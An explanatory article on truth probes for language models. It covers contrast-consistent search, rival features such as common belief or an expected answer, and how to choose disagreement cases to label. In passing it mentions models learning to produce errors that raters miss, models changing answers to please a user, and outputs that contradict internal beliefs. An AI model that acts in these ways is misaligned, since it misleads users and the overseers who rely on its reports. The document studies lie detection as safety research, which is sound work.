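# Finding inputs on which rival truth probes give opposite answers

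## What are rival truth-like features, and why look for inputs that split them?

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as the model processes a sentence and outputs a score for how likely the sentence is to be true. Researchers build these probes because a model's text is an unreliable guide to the information inside it. A model trained to imitate people repeats their misconceptions, and a model trained to get high ratings from people can learn to produce errors that the raters miss. But a probe may track something other than truth. "Is true", "is widely believed" and "is the answer expected here" are different properties, called truth-like features, that coincide on nearly every everyday statement. A probe that tracks any one of them therefore looks like a truth detector, and only an input on which the features differ can show which one it tracks.

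### Probes and how researchers fit them

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each of them. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias:

score(x) = w · h(x) + b

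Here h(x) is the vector of activations for the text x, w is the vector of weights and b is the bias. A sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then maps the score to between 0 and 1, so that it can be treated as a probability of truth. The weights define a direction in activation space, which is why researchers use the term "truth directions".

Researchers usually find the weights using labelled statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) ran statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" through four models and recorded the activations at the final full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence. They subtracted the average activation, so they needed no bias, and then fitted the weights by logistic regression, which adjusts them until true statements score high and false ones low. On simple facts, the probes were almost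 perfect from the early layers on.

Labels run out where people do not know the answer. For that reason Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, designed contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which fits a probe without labels. It starts from yes-no questions and writes each one out twice, once answered "Yes" (x⁺) and once answered "No" (x⁻). The model reads both versions. CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe cannot simply learn which word came last. It then looks for weights that make the following loss small, averaged over all questions:

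[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The left-hand term penalizes inconsistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. The right-hand term is there to prevent a probe from satisfying this by outputting 0.5 for everything. Neither term determines which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, so even this unsupervised method used one bit of information from the labels.

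CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models. Asking the same models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression trained on labels gave 83.7%. In one test, Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of the CCS probe on the same model did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after). So the probe was detecting something other than the answer the model was about to give.

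### Why several features pass the same tests

CCS rests on the idea that truth obeys logical consistency and that few other features do. Common belief obeys it too, because people who believe a statement generally disbelieve its negation. For the misconception that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon, a truth probe might give the statement 0.06 and its negation 0.94, for a loss of 0.0036. A probe for what most people believe might give 0.93 and 0.07, for a similar loss of 0.0049.

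Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved the general version in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes-or-no property h of questions, however arbitrary, the probe defined by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h achieves the lowest possible loss. Its consistency term is [h − h]² = 0, and its confidence term is also zero because one of the two values is always 0. The theorem does not guarantee that a linear probe can express a given property or that training will find it, so Farquhar and colleagues used experiments to investigate those questions.

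In one of them, a language model was given worked examples in which a character called Alice classified short texts by topic. Alice answered correctly except on texts about companies, which she always misclassified because she disliked capitalism. Farquhar and colleagues then fitted CCS probes many times, changing only the random starting weights. Almost half of the probes predicted Alice's wrong answers on company texts. The probes did well on the other topics, so checking them only on animals and films would have given no reason to prefer one probe to another.

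Correct labels do not solve this problem if they come only from inputs where the rival features agree. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) set up a game in which a model must report a secret bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. With the ally, the true bit always matches the answer the rules prescribe, so a probe fitted there on perfect labels could be tracking either. Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B that were fitted with different prompt wording. Both scored 100% on held-out ally trials. On the rival trials, the AUROC for truth (the chance that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one) was 0.986 for one probe and 0.080 for the other, which had very nearly learned the prescribed answer instead.

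Some probes that track a feature other than truth are easy to identify. Poulis and colleagues found that probes fitted in layers 4 to 10 on plain affirmative facts ranked negated sentences almost exactly backwards, so a few sentences containing "not" are enough to rule them out. Probes that pass every such check and match every label collected so far are harder to judge, because any of them may be tracking truth.

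### Burns's proposal and the count of remaining bits

Collin Burns addressed the problem of rivals in a December 2022 companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*. Burns imagined a future language model with far more knowledge than people have, and argued that it would consistently represent only a few truth-like features. It might well represent whether a sentence is true and whether a person would think so, but it would have little use for representing whether Bill Gates in particular would think so. Researchers could list these features by running something like CCS repeatedly, each time searching for a feature uncorrelated with those already found. One of them would be the model's own belief.

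The remaining step is to identify the right candidate on the list. Picking one of N candidates takes log₂ N bits, since each bit halves the list. Burns pictured needing one to three bits, enough for two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not change much. He hoped to get those bits without labels, for instance by using questions that only a superhuman model can answer. The other source is trusted labels, meaning verdicts from someone who has checked.

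Only the logarithm is certain here, and Burns presented every other step as a hypothesis. The CCS experiments, which used models from 2021 or earlier and questions people can answer, test none of these hypotheses. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2021 report that posed the problem of eliciting a model's latent knowledge, replied in the comments that the issue was how simply a model represents truth, and that whether to use labels was secondary. He argued that if truth lies along a single direction, reading it off is much simpler than computing answers designed to look true, and stricter consistency checks should rule out any remaining rivals. He was less sure that a model would represent facts beyond human understanding so simply. He thought it more likely than not, at least for some time past human level, while Burns put the probability at about 75 to 80%.

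Simplicity rules out fewer rivals than this exchange suggests, because the rivals found since have also been simple. Linear probes found both Alice's wrong answers and the prescribed answer in Jayabahu's game.

The claim that there are only a few candidates has drawn the most criticism. Farquhar and colleagues reject it outright. They point out that features representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people are useful for predicting internet text. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger (2023) tried to count the candidates by running CCS twenty times on the same activations, requiring each new probe to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones. Accuracy barely fell from one probe to the next; on UnifiedQA, the first scored 92% and the second 91%. Mixtures of good probes were often good probes too, so Roger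 concluded that picking out the right direction would take at least twenty bits of information.

Burns answered that this counted the wrong thing. Many different planes can divide two well-separated clusters of points in a space with thousands of dimensions, so for his purposes, twenty probes that sort statements into the same two groups are one candidate.

Burns seems right about what to count, and later work shows how to measure it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared probes by a quantity called the Mahalanobis cosine:

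(w_A · Σ w_B) / √[(w_A · Σ w_A)(w_B · Σ w_B)]

The matrix Σ records how the activations vary and covary across the test statements, so the measure is the correlation between the scores of probe A and probe B on those statements. Two orthogonal probes can still have a correlation near one. Ying and colleagues found that the measure predicted almost perfectly how well a probe fitted on one dataset would work on another (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary angle between the probes did much worse (R² = 0.56). In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe that separates "era-believed" from "era-false" statements came out nearly orthogonal to the truth probe. That hints at a separate feature for past belief, but orthogonality alone does not establish one.

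Even by Burns's way of counting, there is more than one candidate. Ying and colleagues fitted probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, but nearly all of them failed (AUROC around 0.55) when a model changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe fitted on every kind of data at once handled those cases too, so current models allow at least two sorts of probe that agree on ordinary statements but disagree on other inputs. Nobody has shown whether the total number of candidates is closer to eight or to a million.

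### What counts as a disagreement case

A correlation is an average over a set of statements, so it can be 0.99 even when two candidates give opposite answers on a few of them. Those few are the useful ones for telling the candidates apart. Suppose candidates A and B each give a text a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the dividing line. The text is a disagreement case at margin m if one score is at least 0.5 + m and the other is at most 0.5 − m. With m = 0.3, one candidate must score the text 0.8 or higher and the other 0.2 or lower.

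The margin filters out disagreements caused by noise, since two fits of the same probe on slightly different data will often give opposite answers near the dividing line. The margin also has to mean the same thing for both candidates, which raw scores do not ensure. For example, doubling a probe's weights and bias raises a score of 0.8 to 0.94 without changing any of its verdicts. CCS probes can also be badly overconfident. Roger found that their loss on new questions was sometimes worse than 0.2, the loss from answering 0.4 to everything. It therefore makes sense to calibrate every candidate on the same ordinary labeled statements before looking for disagreements.

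The goal is to find statements that one candidate scores near 0.95 and the other near 0.05. If such a statement has a definite answer, exactly one candidate is right, and a trusted label will show which. Scores of 0.95 and 0.50 are less useful, because a label can count against the confident candidate but not against the unsure one, which has given no answer. Scores of 0.55 and 0.45 are formally opposite answers, but a label would provide almost no evidence about either candidate.

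The table gives invented scores for three candidates on six statements. The "speaker" is an ordinary person making conversation.

| Statement | Is true | Is widely believed | Is expected by the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Cats are mammals. | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| The Sun is hotter than the Earth. | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Two plus two makes five. | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
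| Sharks are plants. | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

All three candidates get the top five statements right, so a thousand more labels of that kind would not rule any of them out. They disagree on the statement about the Great Wall. A person who checks it will label it false, and that single label is strong evidence against both "widely believed" and "expected by the speaker".

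Those two still agree with each other on every row, so if the list had left out the probe for truth, the table would not help us choose between them. We can separate them by changing the context. For example, a quizmaster might announce a round on popular errors and then read out the line about the Great Wall. The public still believes the line, but the quizmaster expects the answer "false".

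## How much does a label on a disagreement case settle?

A label on the Great Wall statement is worth more than a thousand labels like the one for "Paris is in France", and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose candidates A and B score 1,000 statements and agree on 950 of them. Whatever the correct labels for those 950 are, each one adds a right answer to both tallies or a wrong answer to both. On each of the other 50, exactly one candidate is right. If A is right on a of them, then

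accuracy of A − accuracy of B = [a − (50 − a)] / 1,000

The formula does not include the 950 agreed statements, so they do not need labels if the only question is which candidate is more accurate on these 1,000 statements.

In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, Kuboyama (2026) tested how much labels on disagreement cases settle when the candidates are ordinary classifiers. The study made 108 comparisons across nine datasets, each between four or eight decision trees and logistic regressions that used different subsets of the columns in a data table. On average, at least two candidates disagreed on 20.91% of the rows. Labels on those rows settled which candidate was most accurate in all 108 comparisons, but settled none of them when Kuboyama ranked the candidates by AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, which also depends on how confident each candidate is.

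AUGRC takes a classifier's answers in order from most to least confident. At each stage, it counts the errors so far as a share of the whole pool, and it then averages those shares over all the stages. A confident error raises AUGRC more because it enters the count earlier. Two candidates can therefore give the same answers and still get different results. If A and B both answer "false" to two statements, but A is surer about the first and B is surer about the second, then an error on the first raises A's AUGRC more than B's. Kuboyama found that even with every disagreement row labeled, proving which candidate had won still required labels on agreed rows amounting to 41–42% of the pool.

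If a truth probe only has to classify statements as true or false, labels on disagreement cases are enough to compare it with its rivals. Its confidence also matters if it has to rank a model's statements so that people can review the most suspicious ones. AUROC, the usual metric for truth probes, also depends on ranking, so two probes with identical verdicts can have different AUROCs. Kuboyama's candidates were not truth probes, so the percentages could be quite different for truth probes, but the result for accuracy is arithmetic and holds for any classifiers.

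### Version spaces and query by committee

Researchers have used disagreement between classifiers to choose which inputs to label since at least 1992, when Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed a general method in *Query by committee*. The method draws a committee of classifiers from the version space, which is the set of all classifiers that fit every label collected so far. The next input to label is the one on which the committee disagrees most. The candidates still on Burns's list are a version space.

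*Structural query-by-committee* (2018) sets out a simple version with a committee of two:

1. Pick an unlabeled input at random.
2. Pick two classifiers at random from the version space.
3. If they give the same answer, go back to the start. If they differ, ask for the label and remove every classifier that got it wrong.

Seung and colleagues analyzed two toy problems. In the high-low game, the learner has to locate a hidden threshold on a line by asking whether points lie above or below it. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, ten questions about random points narrow it to an interval 1/6 long on average, while ten questions that each halve the remaining interval narrow it to one 1/1,024 long. In the other problem, a perceptron, which is a linear classifier of the same form as a linear probe, learns to imitate another perceptron. Its error fell exponentially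 with the number of labels when a committee chose the queries, but only as a slow power law when the inputs were random.

*Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) showed that two members are enough for the exponential fall, as long as the information gained per query stays above a fixed minimum. A small committee still wastes some labels. According to *Large deviations for the perceptron model and consequences for active learning* (2019), the method splits the version space exactly in half only when the committee is infinitely large.

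A short list of probes is easier to handle, because a computer can run every candidate on every input and find the most even split directly. If k candidates remain and a statement divides them evenly, a correct label removes half of them. After q such labels there are k/2^q left, so reaching a single candidate takes

q = log₂ k

labels. That is three labels for eight candidates and ten for 1,024, which matches Burns's count of bits, since each error-free label on an even split supplies one bit. No strategy can guarantee a smaller number. The answers to q yes-no questions can form only 2^q different patterns, and each candidate needs a pattern of its own.

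Even splits may not exist, however. If each available statement sets just one of eight candidates against the other seven, finding the right one can take seven labels. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, proved a bound for the cases in between. Their learner is trying to identify a computer program from examples of its inputs and outputs, and it stops when one candidate has more than half of the probability. Let p be the probability that the right candidate has at the start (at most one half), and let γ be the number of bits that every answer is guaranteed to supply. The number of queries is then at most

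⌊(1/γ) · log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. For eight equally likely candidates and even splits, γ is 1 and the bound is three. If the best available questions split the probability three to one, the likelier answer supplies only −log₂(3/4) = 0.415 bits, and the bound rises to five. So moderately uneven splits cost a few extra labels, which is affordable.

Exposing a false truth probe takes many more labels on random inputs than on disagreement cases. Chan and Cotterell point out that a rival that differs from the target on a fraction ε of inputs matches it on m random inputs with probability (1 − ε)^m. If a false probe is wrong on 1% of statements, a researcher needs about 300 random labels for a 95% chance of catching at least one error. The researcher can instead compare the probe's scores with those of a better candidate, which takes no labels, and then a single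 label on a statement where they differ can expose the false probe. On CodeARC, a set of program-guessing problems, Chan and Cotterell's method of choosing informative queries raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language model working alone, and used up to 10.5 fewer examples. The improvement appeared for most but not all of the language models they tried.

### Labels that are sometimes wrong

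One wrong label could remove the right candidate for good, so it is safer to treat labels as evidence than as proof. Suppose that one of two candidates is always right, and that each label has a probability e of being wrong, independently of the other labels and of which candidate is right. On a disagreement case, the label matches the right candidate with probability 1 − e and the wrong one with probability e. Each label therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the candidate it matches by

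(1 − e) / e

With an error rate of 10%, each label multiplies the odds for the candidate it favors by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Three labels that all favor the same candidate turn even odds into 9³ = 729 to 1. A label for the other candidate cancels one of these, so two labels against one leave the odds at only 9 to 1.

| Labeler's error rate | Each label multiplies the odds by | Odds after three unanimous labels | Bits per label on an even split |
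|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 6,859 to 1 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 9 | 729 to 1 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 4 | 64 to 1 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 13 to 1 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 3.4 to 1 | 0.03 |

The last column is 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e), the standard formula for how much information gets through a channel that flips a fraction e of its answers. It shows how the number of labels needed grows with the error rate when the list of candidates is longer. Picking one of 1,024 candidates takes ten perfect labels, but at least about 19 at a 10% error rate and more than 300 at 40%.

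A probe that tracks truth will also misjudge some statements, perhaps because the model is missing a fact. Suppose it misjudges 10% of the disagreement cases, and the labeler independently mislabels 10%. The label then conflicts with the truth-tracking probe whenever exactly one of the two is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. Each label now multiplies the odds by 0.82/0.18 = 4.6 instead of 9, so three unanimous labels give about 95 to 1 instead of 729 to 1, which is still strong evidence.

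All of these figures depend on the errors being independent. Asking one person about the same statement three times does not give three independent labels. If labelers tend to make the same mistakes as one candidate, further labels can strengthen the case for the wrong candidate.

### How rare disagreement is without search

A researcher can simply run the candidates on a large pool of text and wait for them to disagree. How long this takes depends on the correlation r between their scores, which is the Mahalanobis cosine of the two probes. The rate is easy to derive if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) centered on zero and neither probe has a bias. Each verdict then depends only on whether the weighted sum w · h is positive or negative. Dividing each probe's sum by its standard deviation does not change any signs, and the results behave like

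s_A = z₁

s_B = r z₁ + √(1 − r²) z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now treat (z₁, z₂) as a point on a plane. Every direction from the origin is equally likely. Probe A answers "true" on one side of a line through the origin, and probe B does so on one side of another line, tilted from the first by the angle θ = arccos(r). The probes disagree in the two wedges between these lines, which together take up 2θ of the full 2π radians:

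disagreement rate = arccos(r) / π

The expected rate of disagreement is about 10% for r = 0.95, about 4.5% for r = 0.99, and still 1.4% for r = 0.999. Two probes whose scores look almost the same on a scatter plot should therefore give opposite answers on thousands of statements in a pool of 100,000.

Nearly all of those cases are useless because both scores lie close to the dividing line. Suppose we count a disagreement only if the two sums are on opposite sides of zero and each is at least half a standard deviation away from it. This corresponds to the earlier margin of 0.3 if the sums have a standard deviation of about 2.8. The two standardized sums must then differ by at least 1, but at r = 0.95 their difference has a standard deviation of only √(2 × 0.05) = 0.32. Under the same Gaussian assumptions, about one statement in 18,000 meets this criterion. At r = 0.99, fewer than one in a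 trillion does.

A single bell curve does not describe real activations well. A good truth probe sorts ordinary statements into two clusters with few scores in between, so there should be fewer borderline disagreements than the formula predicts. Firm disagreements could be much more common than one in a trillion, because they come from particular kinds of text, such as popular misconceptions. I read the formula as a warning that random sampling will mostly turn up noise near the decision boundary.

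The correlation is still worth measuring first, because it predicted probe transfer well for Ying and colleagues. The ordinary cosine did worse because the activations in their data varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, and the thousands of remaining dimensions add noise to the comparison. In their simulations with five artificial distributions, some with far more extreme values than a Gaussian, the Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 95.7% of the variation in every one, while the ordinary cosine never explained more than 55.3%. These experiments tested predictions of AUROC and did not count opposite verdicts, so they do not confirm the arccos formula. Ying and colleagues also have no theory yet for why the relationship is nearly linear.

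Because r is measured on the test statements, it depends on the pool of text as well as the two probes. The same probes can correlate at 0.99 on encyclopedia sentences but much less on conversations in which a user insists on a wrong answer. Using a different kind of text can therefore help far more than adding more of the same kind.

### Disagreements that come from calibration

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined how often a linear probe on a model's activations firmly contradicts the same model's output, meaning the probability the model gives to each possible answer. It tested two early open models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three datasets: BoolQ (yes-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false claims written by crowdworkers).

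"Cognitive Dissonance" (Liu et al., 2023) sorts the disagreements into three classes. In "confabulation", the model's output is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. In "heterogeneity", the probe is more accurate on some questions and the output on others. In "deception", both are confident, they give opposite answers, and the probe is right. The paper puts "deception" in quotation marks because this pattern does not show that the model intends to mislead anyone.

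The probe and the output rarely gave firm opposite answers on BoolQ and SciQ. Only CREAK had a substantial number of "deception" cases, and it also had many cases in which the probe was wrong. The probes were more accurate than the outputs throughout, but often only slightly. For GPT-J, the probe scored 62.5% and the output 61.8% on BoolQ, and the scores on SciQ were 88.6% and 84.1%. Much of the probes' advantage was in calibration. When a probe gave an answer a 70% probability, the answer was right about 70% of the time, while the outputs were badly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK. A suitably weighted average of the probe and the output raised accuracy on SciQ to 90.5%, so each contained some information that the other lacked.

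These results come from old models and a single prompt format per experiment, and Liu and colleagues suspected that better prompts would change the mix, especially on CREAK. The experiments also compare a probe with a model's output, and two probes might behave differently. Even so, the results are a good reason not to count every difference in answers as a conflict over what is true.

How far a label shifts the odds between two candidates depends on their scores. We can treat each score as the candidate's probability that an error-free label will be "true". If A scores a statement 0.95 and B scores it 0.05, the label "true" multiplies the odds for A by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and "false" does the same for B. If B scores it 0.50 instead, "true" multiplies the odds for A by only 1.9, while "false" favors B by 10 to 1. If the scores are 0.55 and 0.45, either label shifts the odds by a factor of only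 about 1.2, so it would take about 15 such labels, all favoring the same candidate, to match one label on the statement scored 0.95 and 0.05.

### Training classifiers to disagree

If existing candidates rarely disagree firmly, new ones can be trained to do so. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents DivDis, a method that trains such candidates and then uses a few labels to choose among them. The paper's running example is a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier for animals and a classifier for backgrounds both get a perfect score. One labeled photograph of a cow in a desert is enough to choose between them.

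DivDis trains one neural network with several output layers, or heads, each of which is a separate classifier. It needs labeled source data, where the rival features coincide, and unlabeled target data, where they come apart. Training minimizes

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

The L_xent term penalizes each head's errors on the source labels. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data, which is zero when knowing one prediction does not help to guess the other. L_reg keeps the proportion of each answer a head gives near an expected value, so that a head cannot keep the other terms low by giving the same answer to every target input. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among the three terms.

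Lee and colleagues reward statistical independence between the heads, which pushes them toward different features. They avoided rewarding opposite answers directly because a head that always contradicts another one uses the same feature with the sign reversed.

DivDis chooses a head by summing |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| over all pairs of heads for each target input, obtaining labels for the inputs with the largest totals, and keeping the head that gets the most right. The total is also higher for more even splits. With eight fully confident heads, a four-four split produces 16 disagreeing pairs, while a seven-one split produces seven.

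The default was two heads and 16 labels. On images that each combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, one well-chosen label was enough to pick the better head, and 32 randomly chosen labels were also enough. Lee and colleagues also altered standard benchmarks so that a misleading feature predicted the source labels perfectly. In Waterbirds, every water bird in the source data appeared against water and every land bird against land. Accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background was 7.0% with ordinary training, 36.0% with two independently trained networks and labels used to choose between them, and 82.4% with DivDis. In the altered version of MultiNLI, a text dataset in which words like "never" revealed the label, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.8% to 71.5%. In the comparison by number of labels, DivDis with four target labels beat two other methods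 that used 128.

The large gap between DivDis and the independently trained pair means that labels help little in choosing between two candidates that rely on the same misleading feature. This is a reason to search for truth probes that differ from each other, as Burns proposed, before using any labels.

On one altered version of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, DivDis scored 67.1% on the worst group, while an older method called Group DRO scored 83.7%. In a harder test, each image had four parts, any of which could predict the label. With four heads, the best head for the easiest part was 99.4% accurate, but the best head for the hardest part was only 53.4% accurate, barely above guessing. If truth were the hard feature among several easy rivals, a method like this could return a varied set of candidates that doesn't include truth.

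Applying DivDis to probes also requires an unlabeled pool that already contains inputs on which the features differ, like the cow in the desert, because the heads can't disagree without them. Another limit is that DivDis chooses all the inputs to label at once. With two heads this does no harm, but with eight, all 16 labels could fall on statements that divide the heads into the same two groups of four, which would leave four heads tied. Query by committee avoids this by removing the heads that answered wrongly after each label and then looking for a statement that splits the rest.

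### When truth is not on the list

The count of log₂ k labels assumes that one of the k candidates is right. Chan and Cotterell make the same assumption by requiring the target program to have nonzero probability at the start. If no candidate is right, the procedure still selects one, because one side of any true-or-false disagreement must match the label.

Suppose the list contains only the probes for "widely believed" and "expected by the speaker". They give opposite answers on the quizmaster's round on popular errors. The correct label for each line is "false", so a few labels would put the odds in favor of the second probe above 700 to 1. This would show only that the second probe is the better of the two on these inputs. It would still detect what the speaker expects, so it would give wrong answers when a speaker expects something false.

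Labels on statements where the probes agree can reveal errors they share. When an ordinary speaker mentions the Great Wall, both probes answer "true" and both are wrong. This label cannot change how the two probes rank, but it shows that neither reads truth, which comparing them could not have shown. Such cases are hard to find on purpose because the candidates' scores don't show where they are. If all the candidates share an error on 1% of the statements they agree on, a 95% chance of finding one such error again requires labeling about 300 of those statements at random.

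## Which statements separate truth from likelihood, wording and common belief?

Scoring a statement costs far less than labeling it. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, recorded the activations of Llama-3-8B on about 45,000 statements in under two hours with a single graphics card. Once the activations are on disk, scoring them with another probe takes almost no extra time. A researcher can therefore run every candidate over a large pool and ask people only about the statements that divide the candidates. This mining procedure has six steps:

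1. Collect a large pool of statements of many kinds and record the model's activations for each one.
2. Calibrate the candidates on the same ordinary labeled statements, then score the whole pool with all of them.
3. Keep every statement that one candidate scores at 0.5 + m or higher and another at 0.5 − m or lower. If more than two candidates remain, give priority to statements that split them evenly.
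4. Delete duplicates and near-duplicates, including statements that differ only in a name or a number.
5. Sort the rest into groups by topic and sentence form.
6. Draw a few statements at random from each group and get trusted labels for them.

The last three steps keep one kind of statement from using up most of the labels. Suppose 900 statements pass the margin test, and 700 are negated sentences about where cities are. A random sample of 30 would contain about 23 of those, and their labels would mostly repeat the same evidence. Taking three statements from each of ten groups also uses 30 labels, but it tests ten possible differences between the candidates.

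It also makes sense to count the results separately for each group. If candidate A is right about all the negated sentences and candidate B is right about all the popular misconceptions, neither tracks truth everywhere, and a combined total would hide this. The combined total also overrepresents small groups, so weighting each group's accuracy by the group's size gives a better estimate of accuracy across all the disagreement cases.

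### Why a pool of plain facts yields little

Much of the evidence for truth directions comes from very simple statements. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used sentences about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger. They chose simple, uncontroversial facts so that a probe wouldn't fail just because the model didn't know the answer. Such statements are well suited to testing whether a model represents truth at all, but they include very few on which rival probes would give opposite answers.

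Truth correlated with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text at 0.85 for the sentences about cities and 0.95 for the Spanish words. A probe that measured only how likely a text is would look like a good truth detector on both. People who know the subject also believe the true sentences and reject the false ones. Marks and Tegmark accept that their data cannot separate truth from "commonly believed", "verifiable" or "believed by educated people".

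More varied collections contain more disagreements between probes, but their labels are less reliable. Marks and Tegmark borrowed one such collection, CommonClaim, which consists of statements written by a version of GPT-3 and labeled by people. They kept only the statements on which the labelers had agreed, but they warn that some of these are still ambiguous. For example, "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" is labeled true, which is right in botany but wrong in cooking. If two probes disagreed on that statement, its label would not show which probe reads truth, because the answer depends on what "vegetable" means.

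### Negated statements and other changes of wording

Putting "not" into a sentence reverses its truth value and changes little else, so negation is an easy way to find disagreements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS and an earlier classifier by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, and found that both failed to generalize in very basic ways. The tests used LLaMA 30B, according to a shorter version of the paper, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained only on affirmative sentences, did not generalize to negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

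Bürger and colleagues explained the failure with two directions in activation space. They approximated the activations for a statement on a given topic as

â = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a polarity-sensitive direction that points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

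A probe with weights w multiplies these vectors, so the gap between its average scores for true and false statements is

affirmative: 2(w · t_G + w · t_P)

negated: 2(w · t_G − w · t_P)

Suppose one probe has w · t_G = 1 and w · t_P = 3, and another has w · t_G = 1 and w · t_P = 0. The first scores true affirmative sentences 8 points above false ones, but true negated sentences 4 points below false ones. The second scores true sentences 2 points above false ones in both cases. A researcher can't tell the probes apart by labeling affirmative sentences, however many she labels, because both probes score the true ones higher. Bürger and colleagues found that t_G separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. On topics left out of the fitting, t_P had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones.

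How well a probe handles negation depends heavily on the layer it reads. Poulis and colleagues found the reversed rankings of negated sentences, with an AUROC near zero, in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied in a closely related model, each accounted for about 33%. After that, the general direction accounted for the larger share, and probes from the middle layers handled negation well.

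Testing on negations also exposes fewer false candidates in more capable models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B and all six with the instruction-tuned 70B model. Success only required an AUROC above 0.5, which is a low bar. Bao and colleagues attribute the trend to capability, but they read the 8B models at layers 12 and 13, where the polarity-sensitive direction may still have been strong. A later layer might have given a better result.

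Marks and Tegmark suggest that the rival feature could be close association rather than the word "not" itself, such as the association between "Beijing" and "China", which holds whether or not the sentence denies that Beijing is in China. They found a similar reversal in sentences without negation. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false sentences of the form "x is larger than y" separated in one direction, and sentences of the form "x is smaller than y" separated in the opposite direction. In the 70B model, both separated in the same direction. A pool should therefore contain pairs of opposites as well as negations.

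Other changes of wording are less useful for finding disagreements. The general direction that Bürger and colleagues found also worked on German translations and on sentences joined by "and" or "or", even though it was fitted on neither. Probes have more trouble with sentences that require counting, such as this one from Poulis and colleagues: "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe fitted on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on these longer lists, and even a probe fitted on the longer lists reached only 0.82. Probes may disagree on such sentences because the model has not worked out the answer clearly, so these sentences belong in a separate group.

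### Likely falsehoods and unlikely truths

Language models learn by predicting text, so a probe meant to detect truth may instead detect how likely the text is. Marks and Tegmark built a control dataset to test for this. They had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 passages that stated no particular fact, and ended each with either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. A probe fitted to tell these endings apart learns to detect likelihood rather than truth.

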